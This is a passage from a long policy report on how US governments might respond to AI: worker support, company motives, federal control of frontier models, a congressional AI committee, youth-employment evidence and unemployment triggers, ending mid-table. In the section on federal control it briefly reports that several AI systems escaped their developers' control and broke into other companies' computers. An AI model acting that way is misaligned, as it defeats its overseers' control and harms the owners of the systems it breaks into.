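The plans differ partly because they were written for different futures. Horwitz and Moller expect old jobs to disappear and new ones to emerge, so they concentrate on helping people move from one to the other. OpenAI wrote for a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. Anthropic's framework has three levels, for unemployment of about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent, and above historical peaks. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, also distinguishes between scenarios. If joblessness is short-lived, she would insure workers' incomes and help them move to new jobs. If it is widespread and lasting, she would guarantee incomes and put less emphasis on finding people work.

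Several measures are worth having even if AI eliminates few jobs. Better computer systems for unemployment benefits would help in any recession. During the pandemic, many states took months to pay emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Wage insurance would help people who lose jobs to imports or a factory closure, and it costs little when few people claim it. Easier licensing, apprenticeships in nursing and the building trades, and faster data on how employers use AI would also be useful without mass layoffs.

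Other measures make sense only if losses are large. A basic income would be an extremely expensive way to help a few hundred thousand clerks, because nearly all of the money would go to people who had not lost a job. A guarantee of millions of public jobs is hard to justify while private employers are short of workers. New taxes to replace lost income tax become urgent only if wages shrink as a share of the economy, though Congress could design them earlier.

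But large job losses could also make the cheaper measures inadequate. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that widespread displacement would require other policies. Training helps only if there are vacancies, and wage insurance only if people find work. Anthropic warns that some early measures could do harm later by strengthening the link between income and employment, and expects some to be phased out.

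Ownership schemes matter most after large job losses but have to start well before them. A government that waits for mass unemployment will have an empty fund, and the shares it wants to buy may have become expensive. A modest fund or set of accounts is therefore easier to defend now than a basic income, provided that nobody presents it as help for people who lose their jobs in the next few years. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies partly by how well they hold up across scenarios. This is a sensible test when forecasts differ so widely, although a policy that is acceptable in every scenario may be too weak for the worst one.

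### The companies' motives

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the technology whose effects they propose to soften. According to Fortune (2026), critics called OpenAI's paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism", and many readers wondered how far to trust the company's motives.

The charge of public relations is plausible. By June 2026, American opinion of AI had turned sharply negative and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Brookings observed that technology companies had become much more eager to be associated with solutions. OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop its ideas. Anthropic committed more, $350 million across two investments, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Of this, $200 million will pay for research trials and evaluations of public policies, which may be useful but will not support displaced workers on a large scale.

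A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Unemployment insurance with automatic extensions would help the billing clerk just as much whoever suggested it. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* takes roughly this view of OpenAI's paper, granting that readers should be suspicious but finding it more comprehensive than anything governments had produced.

The suspicion that economic plans are a way to avoid regulation is harder to settle. OpenAI (2026) supports safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency and incident reporting. It also wants Congress to pass a federal framework that would require government testing of the most capable models and displace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI is therefore asking for different regulation rather than none, but the effect would depend on whether the federal law was as strict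 as the state laws it replaced. OpenAI's president has also helped fund a political network that wants federal law to override state rules. The company's wording is weaker on economics than on safety, since it "supports" the safety laws while its economic agenda only "contemplates" public wealth funds and tax changes.

If unemployment reached about 10 per cent and the economy could not adapt, Anthropic would support rules and incentives to slow job losses, as long as they applied to every company. Requiring them to apply to every company is reasonable, since a company that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. This position does not commit Anthropic to anything while unemployment stays low.

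A company can also propose a bold plan because it expects Congress to ignore it. Suppose a tax would cost an AI company $1 billion a year and has a 2 per cent chance of becoming law, about the usual rate for bills. The expected cost of endorsing it is at most $20 million a year, even if the tax would have no chance without the endorsement. Good publicity could easily be worth more. Anthropic has written that token taxes deserve serious study even though they would reduce its revenue and profit, but calling for study has an even lower expected cost than an endorsement.

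The best reply is that ideas that cannot pass now may be ready when one of Kingdon's policy windows opens. Lobbying would be better evidence of the companies' intentions. If one of them spent money and political favours to pass a specific tax on itself, such as the one in the token bill, the charge of empty talk would be much weaker.

### The free-market objection

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute reject massive new programmes altogether. They argue that supporters ignore how safety nets have failed in the past, and that such programmes could leave millions of people idle. Uncertainty about AI seems to help their case, because if the disaster never comes, the government will have wasted money on programmes that may be hard to close.

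Research gives only limited support to the fear that unemployment benefits make people idle. Marinescu concludes that generous benefits generally discourage work only a little, and that this matters less when jobs are scarce. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to stop people looking for work, but unemployment was high in both periods. Long benefits could have a larger effect in a healthy labour market, where searching harder is more likely to lead to a job. This favours extending benefits only when unemployment rises, as Wyden's bill would.

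The objection that programmes are premature also applies more to some measures than to others. Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits would cost nothing unless unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, whereas a new apprenticeship university in every state would cost money from the day it opened. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* calls for targeted policies that can adapt, because the effects on jobs will be uneven. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* calls for policies that can help workers today. Better unemployment insurance would do that, since people were losing jobs for ordinary reasons long before AI.

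## Choosing the security measures

On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. Congress did not vote on the letter and had no budget to approve. Help for workers can hardly start with a letter alone, because it needs money from Congress.

A full security programme would combine supply agreements with allies, spending on energy, computing and research, tests of new models, and better defences for power grids, banks and military networks. Rivalry with China gives both parties a reason to support it. In November 2025 Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, led a resolution in favour of keeping the American lead in AI (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). But a resolution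 requires no spending, and Healy and Malhotra's findings on disasters suggest that security spending would win few votes. Unlike flood defences, though, it has support from defence agencies, contractors and politicians who want to beat China.

### Allies and public research

The alliance that VandeHei and Allen imagined in 2025 now partly exists as Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure critical minerals and supply chains for AI. The European Union and several European governments joined in late June 2026, according to Axios (2026), while the Trump administration was withholding the most powerful American models from allies. Europe did not accept American rules, and Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

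The bloc therefore shares supplies but not models or rules. A. J. Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". Allies have good reason to pay for their own models if Washington can cut them off at short notice.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is meant to speed up scientific research and get government, companies and universities to share information. Axios reported that by June 2026 it had attracted a $1 billion partnership with Japan and more than 5,000 proposals, a record for the department. Darío Gil, the undersecretary behind it, said it would last only if Congress provided more money for research and wrote the programme into law. Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found its goals hard to reconcile with four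 decades of decline in public research spending.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a much more ambitious measure, a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any mental task). The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. But the army ran the original Manhattan Project and was the only customer for the atomic bomb. Private companies build today's leading AI models and sell them widely, so the government would have to either pay them to go faster or take over some of their work. Taking over the work would require much more legal authority than signing contracts.

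### Testing models and defending networks

Genesis and the commission's plan are mainly subsidies, whereas testing and network defence are preparation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Its staff look for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. This testing dates back to the Biden administration, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Test results can also reduce fears. In July CAISI and its British counterpart found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other leading models, according to Axios (2026).

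President Trump extended the arrangement by executive order on 2 June 2026, two weeks after industry pushback led him to scrap an earlier version (CIO Dive). Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). An earlier outline had suggested 90 days (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the arrangement covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licensing.

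Trump also gave agencies 30 days to secure military networks and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the Treasury would lead officials in coordinating the search for flaws with AI companies and infrastructure operators, confirming which flaws are real, and deciding which repairs are most urgent. State and local authorities would get better AI tools for defence, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The clearinghouse opened in mid-July, about two weeks late.

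Early access matters because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before criminals can use the same model to find them. Suppose officials discover a flaw on their first day with a new model and tell an electricity company at once, but the company needs 60 days to test and install a repair. A 30-day head start would leave the company exposed for up to 30 days after others got the model, while a 90-day head start would give it enough time to finish the repair.

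Some defences need a law. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, so that it would be harder to use AI to build biological weapons.

### Federal control over new models

Alarm about hacking had begun in April, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. It was so good at getting past security systems that the company let only selected customers use it. Representative Dave Min's office reported that House members voiced worries about it at a quiet meeting. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Mythos and a similar OpenAI model reshaped the administration's AI policy.

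Trump's order ruled out using the order itself to require licences, but ten days later Lutnick sent a letter that used export controls to impose a licence requirement. Under these controls, giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. Kahn (2026) reported that the company disabled the models for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

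The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. The department can restrict access again when it sees fit. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, DW reported.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) went further, citing two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official said the administration did not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials only make requests and companies agree because they remember what happened to Anthropic.

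The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, which models the framework covered and who had seen it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the federal testing centre, which had been renamed by then, were reporting informally to a White House office. That raised doubts about the centre's independence.

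AI companies disclosed the year's most alarming incidents in July and August, too late to have prompted any of the June measures. Several acknowledged that their systems had escaped their control and broken into other companies' computers. These disclosures had more influence on proposals in Congress. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, relies mainly on them as evidence for a much stricter bill.

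Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had rules in place. The department would monitor leading models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

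The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator could apply this to models already on sale, while a lenient one could wait for a system that does nearly everything better than people. The length of the pause is just as uncertain, because any delay in funding or staffing the department would prolong it.

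In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a narrower House bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Commerce Department restrict a model in an emergency, but only after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". This would give the department an explicit power with a legal test, whereas Lutnick had to improvise with export controls. An earlier draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years.

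### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Officials with this much power over models need someone to check how they use it. Several lawmakers and experts told VandeHei and Allen that they wanted a committee like the one that oversaw nuclear weapons. Congress created that committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in 1946, in the same law that put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of nuclear technology. A month after Hiroshima, Arthur Vandenberg, who later steered the Marshall Plan through the Senate, had proposed a joint committee to study the subject.

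The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes how the committee worked. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on it, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. Party leaders usually picked senior members, including some from the defence and foreign affairs committees. Members could stay indefinitely without giving up any other committee seat, so few left. The committee had about 20 staff, while most committees were limited to ten.

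The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Members insisted on hearing about decisions while officials were still making them, which gave the members a say in the outcome. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions on the subject. The committee could also classify its own documents and so keep them from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years but did not know how many nuclear weapons the military had until he joined the joint committee in 1971.

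The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the only permanent joint committee of Congress in modern times to have had the power to write legislation. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it. A majority of its 18 members could approve a bill even if most members from one chamber opposed it. The committee then sent the same bill and report to both chambers. If the chambers passed different versions, committee members negotiated the final text, but only four of the annual Atomic Energy Commission bills between 1958 and 1977 needed such negotiation.

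The committee could also block some decisions without passing a law. From 1951, for example, the AEC had to show the committee any plan to share secret nuclear data with another country, then wait 30 days before acting. Threatening to block a decision was usually enough, because AEC officials consulted the committee so closely.

That closeness eventually discredited the committee. Its members saw developing nuclear power as their mission, and they defended the AEC's budget against other committees. The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and few outsiders had enough information to challenge it. In 1976 Common Cause, a campaign group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

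Both chambers abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in August 1977. By then some members had begun to doubt the safety of reactors, Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and split its work between two agencies, and other committees had taken over parts of the joint committee's jurisdiction. The Democratic majority in the House wanted slower nuclear development and more attention to public health and the spread of nuclear weapons.

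### What a copy for AI would need

Two attempts to create an intelligence committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy have failed. Senator Mike Mansfield cited the committee as a precedent in the 1950s, as the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* records, but the Senate voted his plan down. The commission on the September 11 attacks later recommended the same model, as Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) reports, but neither chamber adopted it.

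Senator Ruben Gallego has asked for a bipartisan Senate committee on AI from the start of the next Congress, in a letter published by his office (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, argues for a joint committee with the House to deal with AI that automates AI research. Only a joint committee could bring the same bill to both chambers, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

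An AI committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would first need the right to get information from companies. In 1946 the government controlled almost all nuclear technology, so requiring one agency to report to the committee gave it access to nearly everything. AI companies hold the equivalent knowledge today, so Congress would have to require them to report on models before release, and the committee would need staff who could judge the reports. Repeating the old requirement to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" would not be enough on its own. Both intelligence committees have had that right since the 1970s, and the September 11 commission still called their oversight dysfunctional.

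An AI committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could not block decisions as that committee did, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law. The AI committee could investigate, publish, write bills and press for cuts to an agency's budget, but it could not stop a model's release by itself.

It would also need a cooperative president. The atomic committee was powerful partly because presidents seldom resisted it. When the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information in the 1950s on the grounds that he was also President Eisenhower's confidential adviser, the committee's members fought him until he left. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president can fire the members of independent agencies, which would make it harder for an AI regulator to side with Congress against the White House.

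Few members of Congress in the 1940s knew much about atomic energy, so most deferred to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. AI affects schools, defence, copyright and jobs, and existing committees would be reluctant to give up all their bills on these subjects to a single AI committee. A committee that dealt only with the security risks of the most advanced models would take fewer bills from them.

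The old formula for seats could also cause deadlock. If each chamber's majority party takes five of that chamber's nine seats, the parties would have nine seats each when they control one chamber each. The atomic committee never faced this problem, and an AI committee would not face it in January 2027, when Democrats take both chambers and would have ten of the 18 seats. Democrats will also be able to subpoena witnesses and documents through ordinary committees. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists planned inquiries into AI companies, data centres, chips and the industry's ties to the White House. These inquiries could start sooner than a new committee, but they are less likely to produce a bill that both parties support.

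### Racing, secrecy and overreaction

Critics of a crash AI programme fear that it would provoke a race. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, only four years after Hiroshima. Supporters reply that China is already competing, so American restraint would only give away the lead.

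A simple calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose a government scores the outcomes as 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. If it thinks the rival will race with probability *p*, racing is worth 2 − *p* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*p*. Racing is better if *p* is above one half. An American crash programme could raise Chinese leaders' estimate of *p* above one half, and their response would seem to justify the programme. But if each government values racing alone at 4 instead of 2, racing is better whatever the other does.

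The choice therefore depends on whether leaders in both countries prefer joint restraint to a lead of their own, and on whether each country could check that the other was holding back. The race objection applies much less to patching software, screening DNA orders or testing models, which reduce the danger without making models more capable.

Secrecy has also drawn objections. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right wanted the White House to publish its testing framework. Large companies had read it, but most developers of open-source models had not. Officials can reply that publishing a classified test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not the procedure, the deadlines or the kinds of model covered. Giving a few members of Congress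 security clearance is a poor substitute for publication, since the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw almost everything and still grew too close to the industry.

Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios in July that "science fiction" fears could lead Washington to overreact, and that some companies hoped for regulation that would benefit them. Nvidia also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells more chips when governments restrict AI less. But the June letter is a fair example of the overreaction he described, because the restrictions were on foreign access, yet Americans lost the models too.

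The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* treats the risk of overreaction as a reason to prepare early. It finds evidence of rapid progress towards AI that can do AI research by itself, but much less certainty about how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. If governments wait, a public backlash could lead to "poorly-reasoned policy measures, such as broad bans on new data centers". Congress could reduce that risk by deciding in advance what evidence it would need to impose an emergency restriction and when the restriction would expire.

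## Deciding when to act on uncertain evidence

Governments have to decide how much evidence should be enough to start helping displaced workers, just as they do for an emergency restriction on AI models. Congress can act before job losses appear, respond after they do, or write a law that starts spending automatically when a published statistic crosses a set value.

A programme that starts early may train people for the wrong jobs, or spend money preparing for harm that never comes. Waiting avoids those mistakes but leaves people without help while Congress negotiates. The last recession of that decade began in December 2007, and Congress did not provide extra weeks of unemployment benefits until the end of June 2008. A law that starts aid automatically when a chosen statistic crosses a threshold removes that delay, but only if the statistic moves when people lose jobs to AI.

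### The dispute of 2025

In August 2025, three Stanford economists started the main dispute with a study of payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the study to June 2026. The records come from the payroll company ADP and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. The economists rank occupations by exposure, roughly how far a language model could take over or speed up the work, and divide them into five groups. They compare how employment has changed in each group since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

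In the 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. The estimate accounted for whether firms were growing or shrinking overall.

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked at the whole labour market and found no clear disruption from AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* explains that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, fewer people should be working in highly exposed jobs. Over 33 months, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure barely changed, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that their method would detect widespread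 disruption but might miss smaller effects.

Both findings can be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. By June 2026 employment in those two groups was 21 percentage points behind the rest. Multiplying the three figures gives a shortfall of at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which is serious for people in their early twenties but hard to see in national totals.

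### The evidence of 2026

The gap for young workers has kept growing. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses across the economy.

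They traced the gap to hiring. Firms were taking on fewer replacements for young workers in exposed jobs, though these workers were not leaving or losing their jobs faster than others. Studies by two regional Federal Reserve banks also point to hiring. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations because people were taking longer to find new jobs. Borovičková and Macaluso's *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026) found a similar pattern, but their *Aggregate or Structural* attributes about half of the overall fall in job-finding to workers with less exposure, so AI cannot be the only cause of the weak job market.

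The summer of 2026 was a harder test because a new class of graduates entered the job market when many firms were already using AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

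The Yale Budget Lab again found no clear link between AI and employment in its 14 October reading, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. In November, however, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million predicted by the 2005 to 2019 trend. The missing workers were not laid off but "not being hired in the first place", according to the researchers quoted in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. A slightly flatter trend line would also reduce the estimate by hundreds of thousands of jobs.

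### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different outcomes. A graduate who can't get a job at a software company might work in a shop, go back to university or stop looking. In each case, there is one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation, but unemployment doesn't rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would detect that change, but Fairlie and Wu would mostly miss it. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI began to reduce hiring in 2023, part of its effect is already in their baseline.

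The samples also differ, since ADP's clients in the study are larger than the typical employer and have more workers in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the difference comes mainly from education, health care and public administration.

Most of the disagreement is about causes. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) offers the Federal Reserve's interest-rate policy as a rival explanation. The payroll data provide little evidence that this policy explains the gap between occupations. In the version of the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 points behind the least exposed fifth. The gap is still 17.8 points after adjusting for each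 occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

Adjusting for education makes far more difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap to 9.1 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8.0, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the education adjustment may remove some of AI's own effect, because language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. Alternatively, degrees may have been losing value for other reasons. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* argues that higher education protects young workers from unemployment less than it used to, whether or not AI is the cause.

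The best evidence that AI is a cause is where the declines occur. Using data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but they did not find the same pattern where users mostly work alongside it. Interest rates would not explain that difference. But exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. By the end of 2026 there was good evidence that firms were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, but it was still unclear how much of this AI had caused.

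### What official statistics miss

The government counts people without work as unemployed only if they have actively looked for a job in the past four weeks. Its household survey is too small to give reliable monthly figures for young people in specific occupations. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation in the data. Employers' tax records on wages are far more complete but generally do not include a worker's occupation.

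None of these sources records whether AI was involved. A group of senators asked in March 2026 for questions about AI to be added to the household survey and the monthly survey of job openings, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Employers would report how many hires, vacancies and layoffs were directly related to their use of AI.

Two bipartisan bills would go further:

- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley, would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Labor Department every quarter. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting* lists what they would report: layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI, and any hiring or retraining connected with it.
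- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat John Hickenlooper, would add questions to federal surveys, track how workers move between affected jobs and encourage companies to share data voluntarily. It would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

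Neither the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) nor the PREPARE Act had become law by early December 2026. Senators introduced the first on 5 November 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026. The PREPARE Act had a subcommittee hearing in July, where Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center asked Congress to add occupations to wage records. This would show which jobs were shrinking without asking employers to explain why.

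Employers' explanations for job cuts have been unreliable so far. New York added a question about AI to its mass-layoff notices in 2025, and no employer cited AI in the following year (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These made up 21 per cent of all announced cuts in 2026 to that point. A company may want to tell investors that AI is saving it money but have little reason to tick a box on a state form. Even the higher count is less than 1 per cent of all American layoffs and dismissals in those months.

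Connecticut's disclosure rule took effect in October 2026, and California's will follow in 2027. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* expresses doubt that employers will admit AI's role in layoffs. The Warner–Hawley bill improves on these state rules by including unfilled positions, where most of the evidence of harm is. But managers may be as unsure of AI's role in an unfilled position as in a layoff.

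### How automatic triggers work

The United States already has one automatic trigger for unemployed workers. Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks of payments for people who have used up their regular benefits, as Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* explains. It works in four steps:

1. A state divides the number of people drawing regular benefits by the number of jobs that unemployment insurance covers, and averages the result over 13 weeks. This is the insured unemployment rate.
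2. The extra benefits start if that rate is at least 5 per cent and at least 120 per cent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can also adopt a test based on ordinary unemployment. It requires a three-month average of at least 6.5 per cent that is also at least 110 per cent of the figure one or two years earlier.
3. Eligible workers get up to 13 more weeks, or up to 20 if the state uses the ordinary unemployment test and the rate has reached 8 per cent.
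4. The benefits stop when the figures no longer meet the test, though each period lasts at least 13 weeks. A new period cannot begin until 13 weeks after the last one ended.

The comparison with earlier years is a serious flaw if AI reduces employment permanently. Suppose the insured unemployment rate rises to 6 per cent and stays there. After two years, the rate is only 100 per cent of its average in the earlier years, so the state fails the 120 per cent test and the extra payments can stop, even though no jobs have come back.

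States normally pay half the cost, which discourages them from adopting the easier test. Senator Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the federal government pay the full cost and would rewrite the triggers. An earlier proposal, summarised by Senator Bennet's office (2025), would have abolished the 13-week wait between periods.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster trigger in 2019 to send households money early in a recession. The Sahm rule compares the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average from the previous twelve months. It signals a recession if the latest average is at least half a percentage point higher. For example, rates of 4.3, 4.5 and 4.7 per cent average 4.5 per cent, which would signal a recession if the lowest earlier average was 4.0 per cent.

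Applied to past data, the rule was triggered early in every American recession since 1970. It was also triggered in July 2024, when the economy was still growing. Unemployment had risen partly because more people had started looking for work, not because employers were making large-scale job cuts.

### A trigger for AI, tested on invented figures

The table uses a hypothetical country with a labour force of 100 million, of whom 4 million are unemployed. In the first three columns, AI leaves another 100,000 people without work every month from month 1. Some lose jobs, and others are graduates whom nobody hires. These columns differ only in how many of these people look for work and so count as unemployed. In the last column, AI takes no jobs, but an ordinary recession raises the unemployment rate by 0.2 percentage points a month until it peaks at 7 per cent.

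| Unemployment rate | All look for work | Half look for work | Three in ten look for work | Ordinary recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Month 3 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Month 6 | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Month 9 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Month 12 | 5.2% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Sahm rule fires | Month 6 | Month 11 | Not within ten years | Month 4 |
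| Rate reaches 8.5% | Month 45 | Month 83 | Month 126 | Never |

The Sahm rule is triggered when the unemployment rate rises by half a point within roughly a year. If everyone left without a job by AI looks for work, this happens after AI has left 600,000 people without jobs. If half of them look, it happens five months later, when the number is 1.1 million. If only three in ten look, unemployment rises by about 0.4 points a year, which is too slow to trigger the rule even after five years, when AI would have left 6 million people without work.

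The 8.5 per cent threshold in Wyden's bill does not have this weakness, because a slow rise eventually reaches it. But reaching it takes nearly four years, even when everyone looks for work. The insured rate in Extended Benefits would perform worst for graduates, who would not raise it even if they looked for work, because they have no earlier job on which to claim benefits.

The Sahm rule triggers soonest in the recession case, where AI has had no effect. That is fine for unemployment benefits, since a laid-off builder needs the money as much as a laid-off accountant. But it would be a mistake for the same trigger to release funds for retraining people out of exposed occupations, or to start a new tax on AI in the middle of a slump. A single national statistic can therefore be a poor trigger for a programme meant only for AI, even if it works well for general relief.

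The hidden losses in the test are possible but do not describe 2026, since Fairlie and Wu looked for graduates outside the labour force and found no significant increase. The speed of the losses is not extreme, though. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (2025) presents a theoretical model fitted to American data. In one outcome, employment eventually falls by 23 per cent, with half of the loss in the first five years, which is nearly twice as fast as in the invented country. In another, AI advances much further but has little effect on employment.

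### Alternative indicators

OpenAI's plan would start extra benefits when measures of AI displacement reach set thresholds, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). However, no official statistic measures such displacement. Several other statistics could replace or supplement the unemployment rate.

| Indicator | Graduates nobody hires | Ordinary recession | Main weakness |
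|---|---|---|---|
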